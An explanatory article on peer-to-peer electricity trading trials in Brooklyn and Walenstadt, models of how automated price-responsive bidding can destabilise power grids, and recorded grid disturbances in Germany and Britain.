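In Brooklyn Microgrid, probably the best-known peer-to-peer electricity project, neighbours paid each other for solar power. Unlike in the trials in Ohio, Washington and the Netherlands, these payments had no effect on any device.

### What the neighbours in Brooklyn bought

In April 2016, Eric Frumin, who had solar panels on a roof in Brooklyn, sold 195 credits to a neighbour, Bob Sauchelli, for 7 cents each. New York law did not allow individuals to sell electricity to each other. GBH's *How blockchain helps Brooklyn dwellers use neighbors solar energy* (2016) explains that the credits represented only the environmental benefits of the power Frumin's panels produced. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Used for ‘First’ Paid Energy Trade Using Blockchain Tech* described the transaction as a direct sale of energy. Sauchelli had been buying similar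 credits from a company in Texas for 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The local credits cost him roughly $8 to $14 a month on top of his normal electricity bill.

LO3 Energy, a Brooklyn start-up, ran the test with the software company ConsenSys. Of the 15 households involved, two produced power and 13 were potential buyers. Smart meters measured the producers' output, and buyers used a web portal to see how many credits were available. People made each purchase themselves, without a bidding agent. The project recorded the sales on a blockchain, a list of transactions that is stored on many computers and is very hard to alter. The list showed who had sold credits to whom, how many, and on what terms.

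The word "microgrid" usually means a local grid that can keep running when the main one fails. Solar United Neighbors' *A microgrid grows in Brooklyn* distinguishes that physical grid, which LO3 had not yet completed, from the trading platform. Participants got their electricity over the wires of Con Edison, New York City's utility. They would have kept paying Con Edison for its poles and wires even if direct sales became legal, according to Green Building Advisor's *A neighborhood microgrid takes shape in Brooklyn*.

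*A Startup in Brooklyn Will Let People Collect and Trade Solar Power* (Kilpatrick, 2017) reported that the project had 50 participants by March 2017. LO3's chief executive expected to open the market that June, but the state first had to decide how to classify the company and its network, according to a New York Times report that EnviroPolitics reprinted in part. Only utilities and approved retail suppliers could sell electricity in New York. The lawyer David Stein warned that unless regulators were more flexible, every household that sold its surplus power might become a regulated retailer.

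Brooklyn Microgrid was still waiting in August 2019, when it petitioned the state's Public Service Commission for a regulatory sandbox, a temporary exemption that allows an experiment. The petition, *Local Renewable Energy Now*, drew 558 supporters and argued that the market would help relieve Con Edison's reliability problems. This is doubtful, because selling surplus power that the panels would have exported anyway does not relieve an overloaded cable.

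Around the end of the year, the project announced that it had permission for a 12-month pilot. Reports differ on what the state had allowed. Microgrid Knowledge's *Brooklyn Microgrid Moves Ahead with Pilot Regulatory Sandbox for Program* credits the approval to the governor's office and describes about 200 participants trading "energy attributes", which appear to be the same kind of credits as in 2016. Sharma (2020), in *Brooklyn Microgrid Gets Approval for Blockchain-based Energy Trading*, relies on the project's director, who described 40 solar owners selling excess energy to 200 consumers, with bids through an app and no minimum price. Neither report cites an order from the Commission, which would be the best evidence of what the exemption covered. Both appeared before trading was supposed to start, so they describe only what was planned.

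LO3 moved on to other customers. It raised $11 million in 2021, when its annual sales were just under $1 million, according to Ledger Insights' *Shell leads $11 million Series B for renewables blockchain startup LO3 Energy*. In March 2022, LO3 Energy (2022) announced that it had installed its software in an Australian shopping centre. A single investment fund managed the solar panels there and supplied all the tenants, so this was not peer-to-peer trade. Cleantech Group's database entry *LO3 Energy*, edited in February 2025, lists the firm as out of business without giving a date or cause.

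The Brooklyn Microgrid produced little evidence about how trading agents behave. The first detailed academic case study, KIT's *Designing blockchain-based microgrid energy markets* (2017), was joint work with LO3. In *Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading in the Real World*, Wörner, Ableitner and colleagues (2019) noted that no data on the Brooklyn market's outcomes were available. They had started their own market in Switzerland and published its results.

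### Quartierstrom

Quartierstrom (German for "district power") ran for a year in the town of Walenstadt, until January 2020. Its 37 participants were 35 households, a flower shop and a nursing home. Together they had solar panels with a peak output of 280 kilowatts and batteries that could store 80 kilowatt-hours. The market's prices determined what participants actually paid.

*Quartierstrom* (Ableitner, Meeuw and colleagues, 2019) describes a bidding system in which participants used a slider in a web app to set the highest price they would pay for a neighbour's solar power. Those with panels also set the lowest price they would accept. Every 15 minutes, a program on the home's meter sent these limits and a quantity to the auction. The quantity was the load the meter had measured over the previous 15 minutes, according to a presentation by Tiefenbeck (2019), one of the project's leaders.

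Each matched buyer and seller in this auction traded at the midpoint between their two prices, not at a common clearing price as in the double auction described earlier. Wörner and colleagues print a sample of orders in which one seller offers 5 kilowatt-hours at 11 centimes and another offers 1 at 13. One buyer wants 7 kilowatt-hours and bids 21 centimes, and a second wants 2 and bids 20. If these were the only orders, the first buyer would get 5 kilowatt-hours at 16 centimes and 1 at 17. The local utility would supply the remaining 3 kilowatt-hours at its normal tariff of 20.75 centimes.

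Wörner and colleagues chose separate prices because earlier research suggested that such prices make collusion harder and are steadier. But a buyer who lowers a bid by 2 centimes pays 1 centime less if the bid is still matched with a seller, so bids are a poor measure of what the electricity is worth to the buyer.

In the Quartierstrom project's best-known finding, 17 of 31 respondents to a survey before the trial said they would pay extra for local energy, but only six participants ever bid more than the utility's tariff during the first three months. Wörner and colleagues conclude that people are less generous with real money than in surveys, and *Bidding on a Peer-to-Peer Energy Market*, which covers the full year, also found no premium for local solar power. That conclusion may well be right, but even a buyer who valued local power had no reason to bid above the tariff when lower bids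 were succeeding. The project's announcement of its results, Quartierstrom (2020), suggests that participants also bid low because they knew local power carried lower grid fees, so their neighbours gained from the sale even at a price below the tariff.

The agents in Walenstadt were simpler than any in the earlier trials. They did not forecast, learn, or switch anything on or off. A household whose bid failed used the same amount of electricity and bought it from the utility. An error in the agent could therefore have caused a wrong bill, but it could not have overloaded a cable.

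*Design and Field Implementation of Blockchain Based Renewable Energy Trading* (2019) describes a Canadian trial in which a program cleared a double auction and then sent each device a control signal for the next interval. The researchers installed the system in a microgrid of four homes, but their main result, a 46% cut in peak demand, comes from simulation.

### How much of the gain was bookkeeping

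The average price between neighbours in Walenstadt was 16.8 centimes in the first three months. The utility paid 9.79 centimes for surplus and charged 20.75 for supply, so buyers and sellers both got better prices than the utility offered.

The market appears to have increased local consumption substantially. Wörner and colleagues report that the group's own solar power covered 26.3% of its demand in those months, compared with 15.5% without the market. Over the full year the figure reached 33%, twice the previous level according to Quartierstrom.

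Most, and possibly all, of that increase comes from how local power was counted. The 15.5% figure includes only the solar power that owners used in their own buildings. Surplus that flowed to the house next door counted as local only if the market had matched the two households, although the current would have flowed there without a market.

By the project's own figures, 16,439 kilowatt-hours of participants' surplus coincided with other participants' demand during the three months. The market matched 14,092 of these. For the other 2,347, the seller wanted more than the buyer would pay, so the accounts recorded a sale to the utility and a purchase from it. The electricity flowed the same way whether or not the market matched it. Counting every kilowatt-hour that coincided, the group's solar panels covered about 28.1% of its demand, and they would have done so without the market unless its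 prices changed when people used electricity.

Prices in Walenstadt may have led some households to change when they used electricity. Prices fell when the sun shone, and many participants said that they now ran appliances more at those times. But Wörner and colleagues calculated their baseline from the same meter readings as their result, so the comparison cannot reveal a change in habits. *Bidding on a Peer-to-Peer Energy Market* concludes that such markets can help to balance supply and demand. The prices encouraged people to use power at the right times, but there is much less evidence of how much they responded.

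For one month, the researchers turned off the sliders and let a formula set the price based on how much solar power was available. Neighbours then got all the surplus they could use, since no sale could fail over price. Just over half of the households said they preferred this, and the follow-up project made automatic pricing permanent. *Empirical case study of a digitally enabled energy community with prosumers*, which followed another trading community for 13 months, also found that people were willing to pay less for local power than expected. Most households probably won't manage prices themselves for long before leaving it to software.

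The software's capabilities depend on the devices it controls. The Quartierstrom team planned to start managing participants' batteries for the whole community in the second half of 2019, which would have let the system change physical electricity flows. The announcement of the project's results includes no findings on this battery management.

The trial also depended on its research budget to subsidize a lower grid fee on local trades. Swiss law did not support the lower fee at the time. It now recognizes local electricity communities, which typically pay 40% less in distribution charges for exchanges within the low-voltage grid, or 20% less if they also use the medium-voltage network.

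### What the blockchain checked

Quartierstrom's blockchain ran on small computers built into the meters, and those of the solar owners and the utility validated transactions. When an order arrived, a validating computer did the following:

1. It worked out the sender's address from the cryptographic key in the order and compared it with the address given.
2. It checked the sender's digital signature against the contents of the order.
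3. If both were correct, it added the order to the auction.

Every 15 minutes, all the computers ran the same auction and agreed on the result. These steps establish who sent an order and that nobody altered it on the way, but they use no information about cable ratings, the voltage on the street or the other power flowing through a transformer.

This system would have accepted the trades in the earlier example, in which two battery owners' combined sales overload a transformer by 1 kilowatt. Both orders would have had valid signatures, the quantities would have matched, and the computers would have reached consensus, so the blockchain would have kept an accurate, permanent record of both sales.

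Developers could add a grid check to the program that clears the auction. The protection would come from the check's network model and measurements, so it would work just as well with an ordinary database as with a blockchain. The computers that keep copies of the record can also agree on a wrong measurement. If a faulty meter reports 1 kilowatt when a battery is exporting 5, every copy will show 1 kilowatt.

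Ableitner and colleagues suggested that the system might one day limit solar output or peaks in demand to protect the local grid, and their meters measured voltage as well as current. A safeguard of that kind should not run on the same hardware as the market. In Walenstadt, one small computer in each home served as the meter, the bidding agent and a connection to the blockchain. The project team repeatedly had hardware failures, which it blamed on error-prone memory cards. If the same computer had also enforced a limit on the battery, one bad memory card could have disabled both the agent and the safeguard.

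### Who pays for an imbalance

An electricity sale can also fail because the seller delivers less than it sold. Suppose a household sells 2 kilowatt-hours for the coming hour and clouds reduce its surplus to 1.2. The buyer's appliances still use 2, and a power station supplies the missing 0.8. The difference between planned and actual electricity use or production is called an imbalance, and the company responsible for it must pay the grid operator.

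In Brooklyn, households could not sell more electricity than they could deliver, because they traded credits for electricity their panels had already produced. In Walenstadt, the agents bid measured quantities, so they promised nothing in advance. The utility covered every shortage and bought every surplus at its standard tariffs. This guarantee would be risky with more capable agents that could sell electricity ahead of time. If the utility made up any shortfall at a fixed price, an agent would lose little by promising more than its battery held.

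The European Union's 2018 renewable energy directive gave households that produce renewable power the right to sell their surplus through peer-to-peer trading, which it defines as a sale under a contract with automated execution and settlement. A 2024 reform added a right to share energy. Under EU electricity market rules, customers who sell or share power, rather than the utility, are by default financially responsible for the imbalances they cause, but they may delegate that responsibility to another company, such as their supplier. If the supplier accepts it for a flat fee, the owner of a trading agent pays nothing extra for imbalances the agent causes.

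Austria introduced this kind of trade in October 2026. The energy ministry's announcement, *Peer-to-Peer-Verträge* (BMWET, 2026), says that producers and consumers can now share electricity under a simple contract, without the legal entity that an energy community needs. The parties choose their own price, which can be zero. They can be in areas served by different network companies, and may pay lower network charges if the exchange is local or regional. The announcement doesn't mention imbalances, so the EU rule is the best guide to who pays for them.

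### Real-time prices and sharing on the bill

The safety of such contracts depends heavily on when the price becomes known. Energy sharing is normally done through billing, and the matching for each settlement period, often 15 minutes, takes place only after the electricity has flowed.

A household might pay its neighbour a fixed 12 cents for shared solar power and its retailer 25 cents for everything else. An agent that controls the household's car charger can lower the bill by charging while the neighbour's panels are producing, because only electricity used in the same period counts as shared. This changes power flows on the street, usually for the better. Because the price never changes, the agent has no reason to do anything sudden. If the bill compared only monthly totals, the agent would also have no reason to wait for the sun.

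When prices change every few minutes and agents see them before acting, the agents have a reason to discharge every battery on the street as soon as the price rises, and perhaps to stop as soon as it falls. The Olympic Peninsula market used such prices. Quartierstrom calculated its prices every 15 minutes, but only from electricity that people had already used.

Austria's contracts could take either form. The ministry lets the parties set the price, and in its announcement it mentions no rule against a price that follows the wholesale market every 15 minutes, with software acting on it for both buyer and seller. Large companies may also take part, sharing power from up to 6 megawatts of generating capacity at each metering point, which equals the output of 1,200 home batteries discharging at 5 kilowatts each.

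## Models of how automated bidding can destabilise a grid

An agent that uses less electricity when the price rises also helps set the next price. Thousands of agents acting together can move the price far enough to change what they all do next. Engineers have modelled this feedback loop since at least the 1990s, mostly for wholesale markets and air conditioners.

### The loop between price and demand

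Suppose a platform posts a price, measures how much its customers use, and sets the next price accordingly. Each extra kilowatt of demand raises the next price by 0.02 cents, and each extra cent cuts demand by 40 kilowatts. One day, demand is 10 kilowatts above the level at which the market would settle:

1. The next price is 0.2 cents too high.
2. The agents cut back, and demand falls to 8 kilowatts below the settled level.
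3. The following price is 0.16 cents too low, and demand rises to 6.4 kilowatts above it.

Each round multiplies the error by −0.02 × 40 = −0.8. The minus sign means demand alternates between too high and too low. Because 0.8 is less than 1, the error shrinks toward zero.

If the agents are more responsive and cut demand by 60 kilowatts for each extra cent, the factor becomes −1.2 and the error grows every round. Each agent is only buying less when electricity is expensive, so this can happen without any malfunction or attempt at manipulation. The swings stop growing only when they reach an outside limit, such as a price cap or the full power of the batteries.

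One remedy is to stagger the response. If a random half of the agents respond in each round and the rest carry on as before, 5 kilowatts of the 10-kilowatt error remain and the responding half contributes −6 kilowatts. The new error is −1 kilowatt, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 1.2) = −0.1.

| Round | 40 kW per cent | 60 kW per cent | 60 kW per cent, half respond |
|---|---|---|---|
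| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −8 | −12 | −1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −5.1 | −17.3 | −0.01 |

If agents respond by 60 kilowatts for each one-cent change in price, having one in ten skip each round would be enough to prevent instability. At 250 kilowatts, more than two-thirds would have to skip. This is why some grid rules make certain devices wait a random time before they respond.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved a general version of this result. They define relative price elasticity as the ratio of demand's response to supply's response for a given percentage change in price. In the example, supply grows by 50 kilowatts for each extra cent, so the ratio is 40/50 = 0.8 in the first case and 60/50 = 1.2 in the second. If the ratio stays below 1 at every price, the market settles. Volatility can still be high when the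 ratio is close to 1, because their upper bound on it is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio). The bound is five times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5.

A market can be stable with a ratio above 1, because fixed demand, which does not respond to price, helps stabilise it. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example that is stable for this reason even though the ordinary ratio reaches 2. In one of their simulations, nearly all demand responded to a price that changed every five minutes, and the market was about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In another, with different costs and much more fixed demand, it was 2.3 times as volatile. They conclude that putting a small share of customers on real-time prices is unlikely to do much harm.

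The proof assumes that lines, generators and reserves have unlimited capacity. It also assumes that the operator expects demand in the next interval to equal demand in the last one. In the simulations, forecasts that averaged several past intervals did not stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

For peer-to-peer trading, the most important assumption is that consumers do not bid, so the operator learns how they respond to a price only after setting it. In a double auction, agents submit their bids first, and the auction can find the price at which supply meets demand in a single step. The result therefore applies most directly to platforms that post a price and then observe the response. Auctions can also oscillate, but for a different reason related to the devices.

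### Many agents, one price

Agents can end up buying at the same time even when their purchases have no effect on the price. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) simulates a million consumers with flexible tasks such as washing or heating. Each consumer has a limit on the price it will accept. When the market price falls to that limit, the consumer buys and then lowers the limit, because the need has passed. While waiting, it occasionally raises the limit. The consumers do not communicate, and the price fluctuates at random.

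On average, 979 of the million consumers buy at any moment. When the price drops unusually low, every consumer whose price limit is above it buys at once, and demand can exceed 100 times its average. Prices below half the average occur 0.14% of the time but account for 16% of all purchases.

Krause and colleagues call this a toy model, and the hundredfold peaks depend heavily on how rarely each consumer buys, about once in a thousand steps. By contrast, a heat pump that runs a quarter of the time can never use more than four times its average. The model also leaves out all demand that cannot be shifted. Still, it shows that having many independent buyers does not guarantee smooth total demand if they all follow the same price.

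Batteries are a more realistic case. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households behind one transformer, half of them with a 4-kilowatt battery and a tariff that follows the hourly wholesale price. The simulation used actual 2025 prices, which the batteries could not influence. All the batteries charged or discharged at full power together in 169 hours of the year, and the local peak, measured as the average of the highest 1% of hours, rose by 83%. New peaks appeared once 15–20% of households had a battery, usually on winter nights when the grid had previously been lightly loaded.

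Hirth's literature review includes a randomised British experiment with 708 solar and battery installations in low-income households. Their tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Average imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before installation. These homes had a fixed price schedule and did not bid in a market, so even very simple automation can create a new peak.

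### Demand that comes back

An air conditioner that stays off during an expensive hour leaves a warm house, which needs more cooling later. An auction that clears perfectly every five minutes can therefore still cause problems in the next hour. *Stability Analysis of Multi-Period Electricity Market with Heterogeneous Dynamic Assets* (2017) describes this as another loop, in which the state of the devices determines the clearing price and their consumption at that price determines their state in the next round.

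*Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners in a five-minute market. That market, like the one on the Olympic Peninsula, used the price to keep demand within a feeder's limit. The base price was $42 per megawatt-hour for the first six hours, $20 for the next six, and $9 after that.

The houses started at different temperatures. At $42, few bid enough to run their air conditioners, and after about 200 minutes their temperatures had converged. When the price dropped to $20, nearly all needed cooling at once, and the auction held demand flat at the feeder's limit for hours. At $9, demand began to swing widely. Groups of air conditioners switched on together, cooled their houses and switched off together, so demand repeatedly hit the limit. The long expensive period had removed the differences between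 houses that normally keep the total load smooth.

Giving each household a different desired temperature barely helped because, as on the Olympic Peninsula, the bid for a house at 22°C set to 21°C is much like the bid for a house at 25°C set to 24°C. A base price that fluctuated only between $20 and $30 was enough to make demand jump up and down.

Protecting equipment can worsen the instability. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2018) models a "lockout" that keeps a device off once its storage is full, until the level falls below a set point, for example 70%. The lockout prevents rapid switching, but it also lengthens the periods in which a synchronised group of devices is all on or all off.

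The same paper reduces the problem to one factor, a − γβK, which plays the same role as the −0.8 and −1.2 above. The term a is the share of stored energy (or coolness) left after one round, and γ is how much a round at full power adds. β is how steeply the bid falls as the device fills up, and K converts a bid into power. With a = 0.9, γ = 0.1, β = 50 and K = 0.02, the factor is 0.8 and the market settles smoothly. With a = 0.7, γ = 0.25, β = 150 and K = 0.05, it is −1.175 and the swings grow. Nazir and Hiskens conclude that poorly insulated houses with large air conditioners and aggressive bids are a risk to stability.

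However, the second case is extreme. The paper defines K as the number that converts the highest bid into full power. With a highest bid of 150, K would be 1/150, the factor would be 0.45, and the market would settle. Real devices also can't exceed full power, so the swings would level off. The calculation is a good reason to limit how steeply agents bid, but it doesn't show that a market of ordinary air conditioners would diverge. The simulation of 1,000 units is better evidence of a problem, because its swings stay within the equipment's limits.

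*Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) describes deferred demand as a backlog. When consumers respond only to past and present prices, the market is stable if the marginal discomfort of a growing backlog, relative to the marginal cost of supply, stays below a fixed threshold. Consumers who also consider their own past consumption can make the market more stable, provided the penalty they incur for departing from normal demand is large enough. A designer could build such a penalty into a bidding agent, but its owner would lose some savings.

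### Old prices

Delay can make a useful correction harmful. If news of a shortage arrives after the shortage has ended, agents reduce demand when there is power to spare. Nutaro and Protopopescu (2009), in *The impact of market clearing time and price signal delay*, added communication delays to an earlier model of a power market. They found an upper limit on the time between clearings and on the delay of the price signal, beyond which the market becomes unstable.

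In the staggered market in the table, half the agents respond each round, each one-cent change in price shifts 60 kilowatts, and errors almost vanish in one round. If the agents act on prices that are four rounds older, errors still die out, but much more slowly. At five rounds, which is 25 minutes in a market that clears every five minutes, errors grow. If each cent shifted only 40 kilowatts, errors would not grow in this simple model however long the delay, so limiting the strength of the response also protects against slow data.

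Customers cause some of the delay. *Dynamic Modeling of Price Responsive Demand in Real-time Electricity Market* (2016) found that a price-responsive load in Texas reacted late when prices surged at peak hours, though it used data from only that one customer. Bidding agents would probably respond faster than people or factories do, but they would also make demand more sensitive to price, which pushes the market towards instability.

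### Trades that clear but do not fit the feeder

Nazir and Hiskens simulated an auction that has one limit for the whole feeder and, they point out, ignores the structure of the network behind it. Suppose a feeder can carry 500 kilowatts and splits into two branches that can carry 300 each. If the auction accepts bids for 480 kilowatts, the feeder stays within its limit, but if 400 of those kilowatts are on one branch, that branch is overloaded by a third.

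A limit for every branch would prevent this overload, and later tests of network-aware clearing show how well that works. But limits can also make demand oscillate. In another of Nazir and Hiskens's simulations, the base price alternated between $14 and $24. Each time it fell, all the air conditioners would have run, but the feeder's limit allowed only the highest bidders to do so. Once those houses had cooled, their air conditioners switched off together and the next group switched on. Demand never exceeded the limit, but it oscillated quickly below it.

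Nazir and Hiskens's 2018 remedy is a coordinator that predicts how the whole group of devices will respond over several rounds and chooses prices accordingly. In simulation, this kept the feeder within its capacity and avoided the oscillations. The coordinator needs a good model of the devices, which is a reasonable requirement for thermostats with a fixed formula. But the model could soon become wrong if an agent keeps learning or its supplier updates it overnight.

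### Do variety, storage and forward prices calm the market?

Many economists would object that such models leave out the adjustments that make markets work. When too many batteries charge in a cheap hour, the price in that hour rises. Batteries with different owners and costs then charge at different times, and retailers who can foresee the extra demand buy electricity for it in advance.

Hirth's simulations are the best test of this argument. The 83% increase occurred when the batteries could not influence prices. When Hirth let the German wholesale price respond to the charging and discharging of the national fleet, the same batteries reduced the local peak by 6%, and the number of hours in which they all ran at full power at once fell from 169 to 7.

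National demand, minus wind and solar output, dips at night in roughly the shape of a V. Batteries charge during the dip, filling the bottom of the V until the price there is flat. If they charge E gigawatt-hours in total and the sides of the V have a slope of r gigawatts per hour, their highest combined power is √(rE). In Hirth's example, E is 76 and r is 3.9, which gives about 17 gigawatts, or 91 kilowatts for each of 190,000 similar local grids. Other demand on each grid at that hour is 68 kilowatts, so the total is 159 kilowatts, below the old peak of 169 kilowatts.

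The result depends on the batteries being spread evenly, because a national price cannot correct for batteries clustered on one street. If only half of the local grids have batteries, the charging peak in each of those grids rises by a factor of √2 to about 129 kilowatts. The total is then 197 kilowatts, well above the old peak.

Cars are harder to accommodate because they charge at higher power. In Hirth (2026), *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, half of the households have a car that charges when prices are low. The local peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% when prices respond. These figures subtract the growth in total electricity use that the cars cause, but a transformer has to carry the whole load. Without that adjustment, the peak rises by about a quarter even when prices respond. If the cars are concentrated in a quarter of the local grids, the adjusted peak rises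 by about three-quarters.

Hirth makes a strong case that most earlier work exaggerated the danger. Only four of the 38 simulation studies of car charging, and none of the 18 on home batteries, let the wholesale price respond to demand. One of the four, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, is less reassuring than Hirth's result. It found that even with responsive prices, charging added up to 40 gigawatts to German demand in single hours, and up to 7.8 gigawatts had to be curtailed to protect transformers.

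A larger gap in the argument is that the model does not show that a real market would reach the prices Hirth calculates, at which nobody wants to change their plans. Hirth also assumes that retailers correctly predict their customers' response, but reports anecdotal evidence that they do not yet anticipate the response of cars at all.

If the batteries are identical, charging may not settle into a stable pattern even when retailers predict it correctly. Suppose three night hours end up with the same price, so no battery has a reason to prefer one of them. If one hour is slightly cheaper, every battery moves there, and once retailers expect the move, that hour becomes the most expensive. Charging can then flip between hours. Hirth notes that differences between batteries, or wear costs that rise with use, can prevent this. A retailer that controls the batteries directly can also avoid it.

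Variety among agents helps only if it changes what they bid. Differences in wear costs change bids, but differences in thermostat settings did not in Nazir and Hiskens's simulation. Ten thousand households with the same battery and bidding software therefore have less variety than one would expect from so many households.

One possible advantage of a local market over a national tariff is that its price can respond to the load on its own feeder. The closest evidence is Flath and Gottwalt's simulation, reviewed by Hirth, of a microgrid with 900 households, electric cars and wind power. Compared with a flat tariff, a price fixed before the cars responded raised the peak need for reserves more than tenfold, while a price that the operator kept updating as the cars responded brought it well below the flat-tariff level. A local market could therefore be safer or far more dangerous than no market,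 depending on whether its price accounts for the response before anyone acts.

The exchange of forecasts in the Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration was designed for this purpose. About 50 megawatts of load took part, enough to cause disruptions of its own, according to Greentech Media. Negotiating over forecasts removes the need to guess how devices will respond to a posted price, as long as the devices then use the power they forecast.

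Learning agents do not necessarily add to instability. In *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) trained agents that control storage or many small devices in a simulated wholesale market. Training reliably settled on strategies that no agent could improve by a small change. They proved that when the price rises linearly with demand, the agents' interests align in a way that favours this outcome. They had no such guarantee for a more realistic price curve, but training still converged. However, the method calculates each agent's improvements directly from the simulator, and the model has no network limits, so the results provide little evidence about agents that learn by trial and error in a live market on a congested feeder.

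The 2025 paper *Optimization without Future Compromises?* used demand data from the Pacific Northwest project, and its learning agents lowered the highest power peak by 13.8 kilowatts compared with an earlier coordination method. The agents shared a goal that included flattening the total load. An agent that pursues only its owner's profit would flatten the load only if prices made that profitable.

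### From one street to the whole grid

Most overloads would stay local. A fuse blows, one street loses power, and the rest of the grid hardly notices the loss of 100 homes. An overload could spread in roughly these steps:

1. A price spike reaches many streets at once, and their batteries all start to discharge.
2. Voltage rises on the weaker feeders, and inverters there shut down to protect themselves. Elsewhere, fuses disconnect whole streets.
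3. Supply that the market was counting on disappears within seconds, and frequency falls.
4. If reserves cannot make up the difference, frequency reaches the level at which automatic equipment disconnects generators or entire districts.
5. When power returns, every heater, charger and battery that has been waiting tries to run at once, which can overload the same transformers again.

None of the models above covers this whole sequence. Roozbehani and colleagues leave out network limits, and Hirth measures the load on a transformer but not what happens after it fails. Evidence for the later steps comes mainly from recorded disturbances, in which the devices that acted together were usually not trading.

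How dangerous this is depends on a grid's reserves. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 megawatts of its fastest automatic reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large power-station units. If 600,000 home batteries started discharging at 5 kilowatts each, they would match that reserve, as would 300,000 switching from full charging to full discharging. About 273,000 cars at 11 kilowatts each would also match it, and that is less than 3% of the 9.5 million price-responsive cars in Hirth's German scenario.

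The speed of the change in demand matters as much as its size. If the same cars took 15 minutes to start charging, power stations and slower reserves would have time to raise their output. A smaller fleet could also exhaust the fast reserve if part of it is already in use. On an island with 30 megawatts of fast reserve, 6,000 home batteries would be enough to exhaust it.

A neighbourhood market of 100 homes, each with a 5-kilowatt battery, can move half a megawatt. It would take 6,000 such neighbourhoods acting within seconds of each other to use up Europe's fast reserve. Separate markets with their own prices are unlikely to do that by chance, but a shared wholesale price feed could make them act together, as could a faulty update from a company that supplies bidding software to all of them.

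## Recorded disturbances in which many devices acted together

A shared protection setting can make many devices act together, just as a shared price can. On several large grids, such settings have made solar inverters, small generators or data centres react to the same change in frequency or voltage. Investigators do not blame trading software for any of these events, but the records show how a real grid behaves after many devices switch at once, which most of the models leave out.

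### The 50.2-hertz problem

German rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible role at the time. High frequency indicates too much supply, so switching off a few panels could only help.

By 2011, Germany had so many solar panels that the 50.2-hertz switch-off rule had become dangerous. On a sunny day, about 9,000 megawatts could have switched off at that frequency, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, an explanation from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The European grid's reserves could replace only 3,000 megawatts. A surplus would have turned into a much larger shortage, which might have pulled the frequency down to 49.5 hertz. At that point, wind, biomass and other plants with a combined capacity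 of 27,000 megawatts would have switched off too.

Engineers found the problem in studies before any disturbance triggered it. The problem did not involve trading software, and every inverter would have been following the rules if a disturbance had triggered it.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by a German network-technology forum, proposed giving some inverters different switch-off points and making others reduce their output gradually. Suppose the frequency rises to 50.3 hertz while 9,000 megawatts of solar power is running:

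- Under the old rule, all 9,000 megawatts switch off.
- If the switch-off points are spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz, 900 megawatts switch off.
- If each inverter cuts its output by 4% for every 0.1 hertz above 50.2, the grid loses 360 megawatts.

About 315,000 installations needed the change, and most required a visit from a technician. FNN put the cost at €65–175 million, or roughly €210 to €560 per installation. A 2012 ordinance made the retrofit compulsory, and FNN's plan exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less. pv Europe reports that, according to the solar industry, the larger systems now switch off at different frequencies and new inverters reduce their output gradually.

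A supplier could correct a trading agent over the internet without visiting anyone, although a faulty update would spread just as easily.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52, and protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. About a minute later, 1.15 million customers lost power. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, gives this sequence of losses:

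| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 1 second | Small generators react to a jolt in the voltage | 150 |
| | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 |
| | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops | 244 |
| | Small generators react to the rapid fall in frequency | 350–430 |
| About 1 minute | Gas turbine at Little Barford stops | 210 |
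| Soon after | Small generators switch off at 49 hertz | about 200 |
| At 48.8 hertz | More small generators disappear as operators cut off customers | about 550 |
| About 1.5 minutes | Staff stop the second gas turbine | 187 |

The grid operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000 megawatts but lost about 1,500 almost immediately. The reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz, but the loss of the first gas turbine pushed the frequency down again. At 48.8 hertz, automatic equipment disconnected 892 megawatts of demand, the last resort for preventing a wider collapse. Demand on the high-voltage grid fell by only 350 megawatts. Ofgem inferred the 550 megawatts in the table from that difference and could not explain them.

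The frequency returned to normal within five minutes, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes. The railways took longer to recover. Software shut down 29 trains when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and 22 of them could not restart until a technician arrived.

Many of the small generators had a device that switches them off if their local line loses its connection to the main grid. The device treats a rapid change in frequency as a sign of such a loss, and on older generators the threshold was 0.125 hertz per second. MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, give the formula for how fast frequency falls after a sudden loss:

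rate = (lost power × 50) / (2 × stored energy)

Together, all the heavy machines spinning in step with the grid stored about 220,000 megawatt-seconds of energy that afternoon. With that much stored energy, the first two losses, totaling 887 megawatts, would change the grid's frequency by 0.101 hertz per second. The loss of the steam turbine brought the total to 1,131 megawatts and the rate to 0.129 hertz per second, just over the threshold. On this simple calculation, the last 244 megawatts set off the next wave of disconnections. About 49,000 home batteries, each discharging at 5 kilowatts, would have the same effect as that last loss if they all stopped within that second.

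Reserve providers that should have responded within ten seconds also delivered 17% less than required. Ofgem thought that full delivery would not have been enough to keep customers connected. MacIver and colleagues found in simulation that either better delivery or up-to-date settings on the small generators could have been enough. Their model reproduces the recorded frequency very closely, so their finding deserves more weight, although it depends on generation losses that nobody measured directly.

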